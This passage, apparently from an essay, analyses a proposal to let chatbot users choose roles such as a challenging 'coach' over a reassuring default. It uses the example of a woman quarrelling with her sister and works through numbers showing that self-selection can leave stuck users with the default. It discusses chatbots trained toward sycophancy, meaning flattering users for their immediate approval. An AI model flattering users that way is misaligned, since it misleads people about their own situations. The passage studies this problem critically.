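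This largely answers her complaint. Anderson and colleagues compare their ideal chatbot with parents, therapists and mentors, who earn trust by saying unwelcome things. The comparison with parents suits children better than adults. A therapist's client, however, has agreed to some discomfort, and a user who chose the coach would be agreeing to something similar. Choosing the coach could also make the challenge more effective, since heavy-handed guidance tends to provoke resistance. A woman who feels lectured about her sister may defend the break more firmly.

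They do not think a settings page would be enough. If the underlying model were still trained on immediate approval, that training would conflict with the instructions for the coach. They also want companies to disclose what each mode optimises for, so that companies cannot change only the old chatbot's tone and present it as a new mode with a reassuring name.

An obvious weakness of the proposal is that the people who most need a challenge may not choose one. Suppose 100 users ask about family quarrels and 20 of them are stuck in a cycle of reassurance. If 10% of those 20 and 40% of the other 80 choose the coach, it will have 34 users, of whom 2 are stuck. The company could report excellent results for the coach while 18 of the 20 people with the most to gain stayed with the default.

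Nobody has measured these proportions. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants preferred to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, but they had not seen a description of what each chatbot was for. People might choose differently from a plain list of roles, and the wording of that list would influence them. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer users, and they want outsiders to be able to audit these choices.

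Some people may also choose to be challenged when they do not need it. The woman whose sister has belittled her since childhood might pick the coach because she believes she deserves criticism. A coach that questioned every complaint about the sister would reinforce what the sister had taught her. The coach has to be able to challenge her low opinion of herself as well as her account of the quarrel.

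When the user chooses also matters. A company could ask about roles in the afternoon and keep the setting until the user changes it. It could also let the woman choose in advance to delay any switch away from the coach until the next morning. This departs from Anderson and colleagues' proposal, under which users can always override the mode. The delay would be safer if it applied only to the role and left crisis support and ordinary help available at any hour.

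Anderson and colleagues suggest that a wellbeing mode should watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, then point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. They apply this only to people already in that mode, which leaves out users who never open the settings. A developer could extend the question to the default chatbot, where most of the stuck users in the example would be. If the chatbot asked the woman on the tenth night, "Would you like me to challenge you on this?", she would still decide for herself, and she would learn of an option she may not have known about.

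The default also needs protection, because many users will never choose a role. A developer could keep the rule against unwarranted verdicts in every role unless the user explicitly asks for partiality, and let the roles differ in how much more they challenge the user. The concierge would still write the letter to the sister without lecturing the user, but it would not volunteer that she deserved it.
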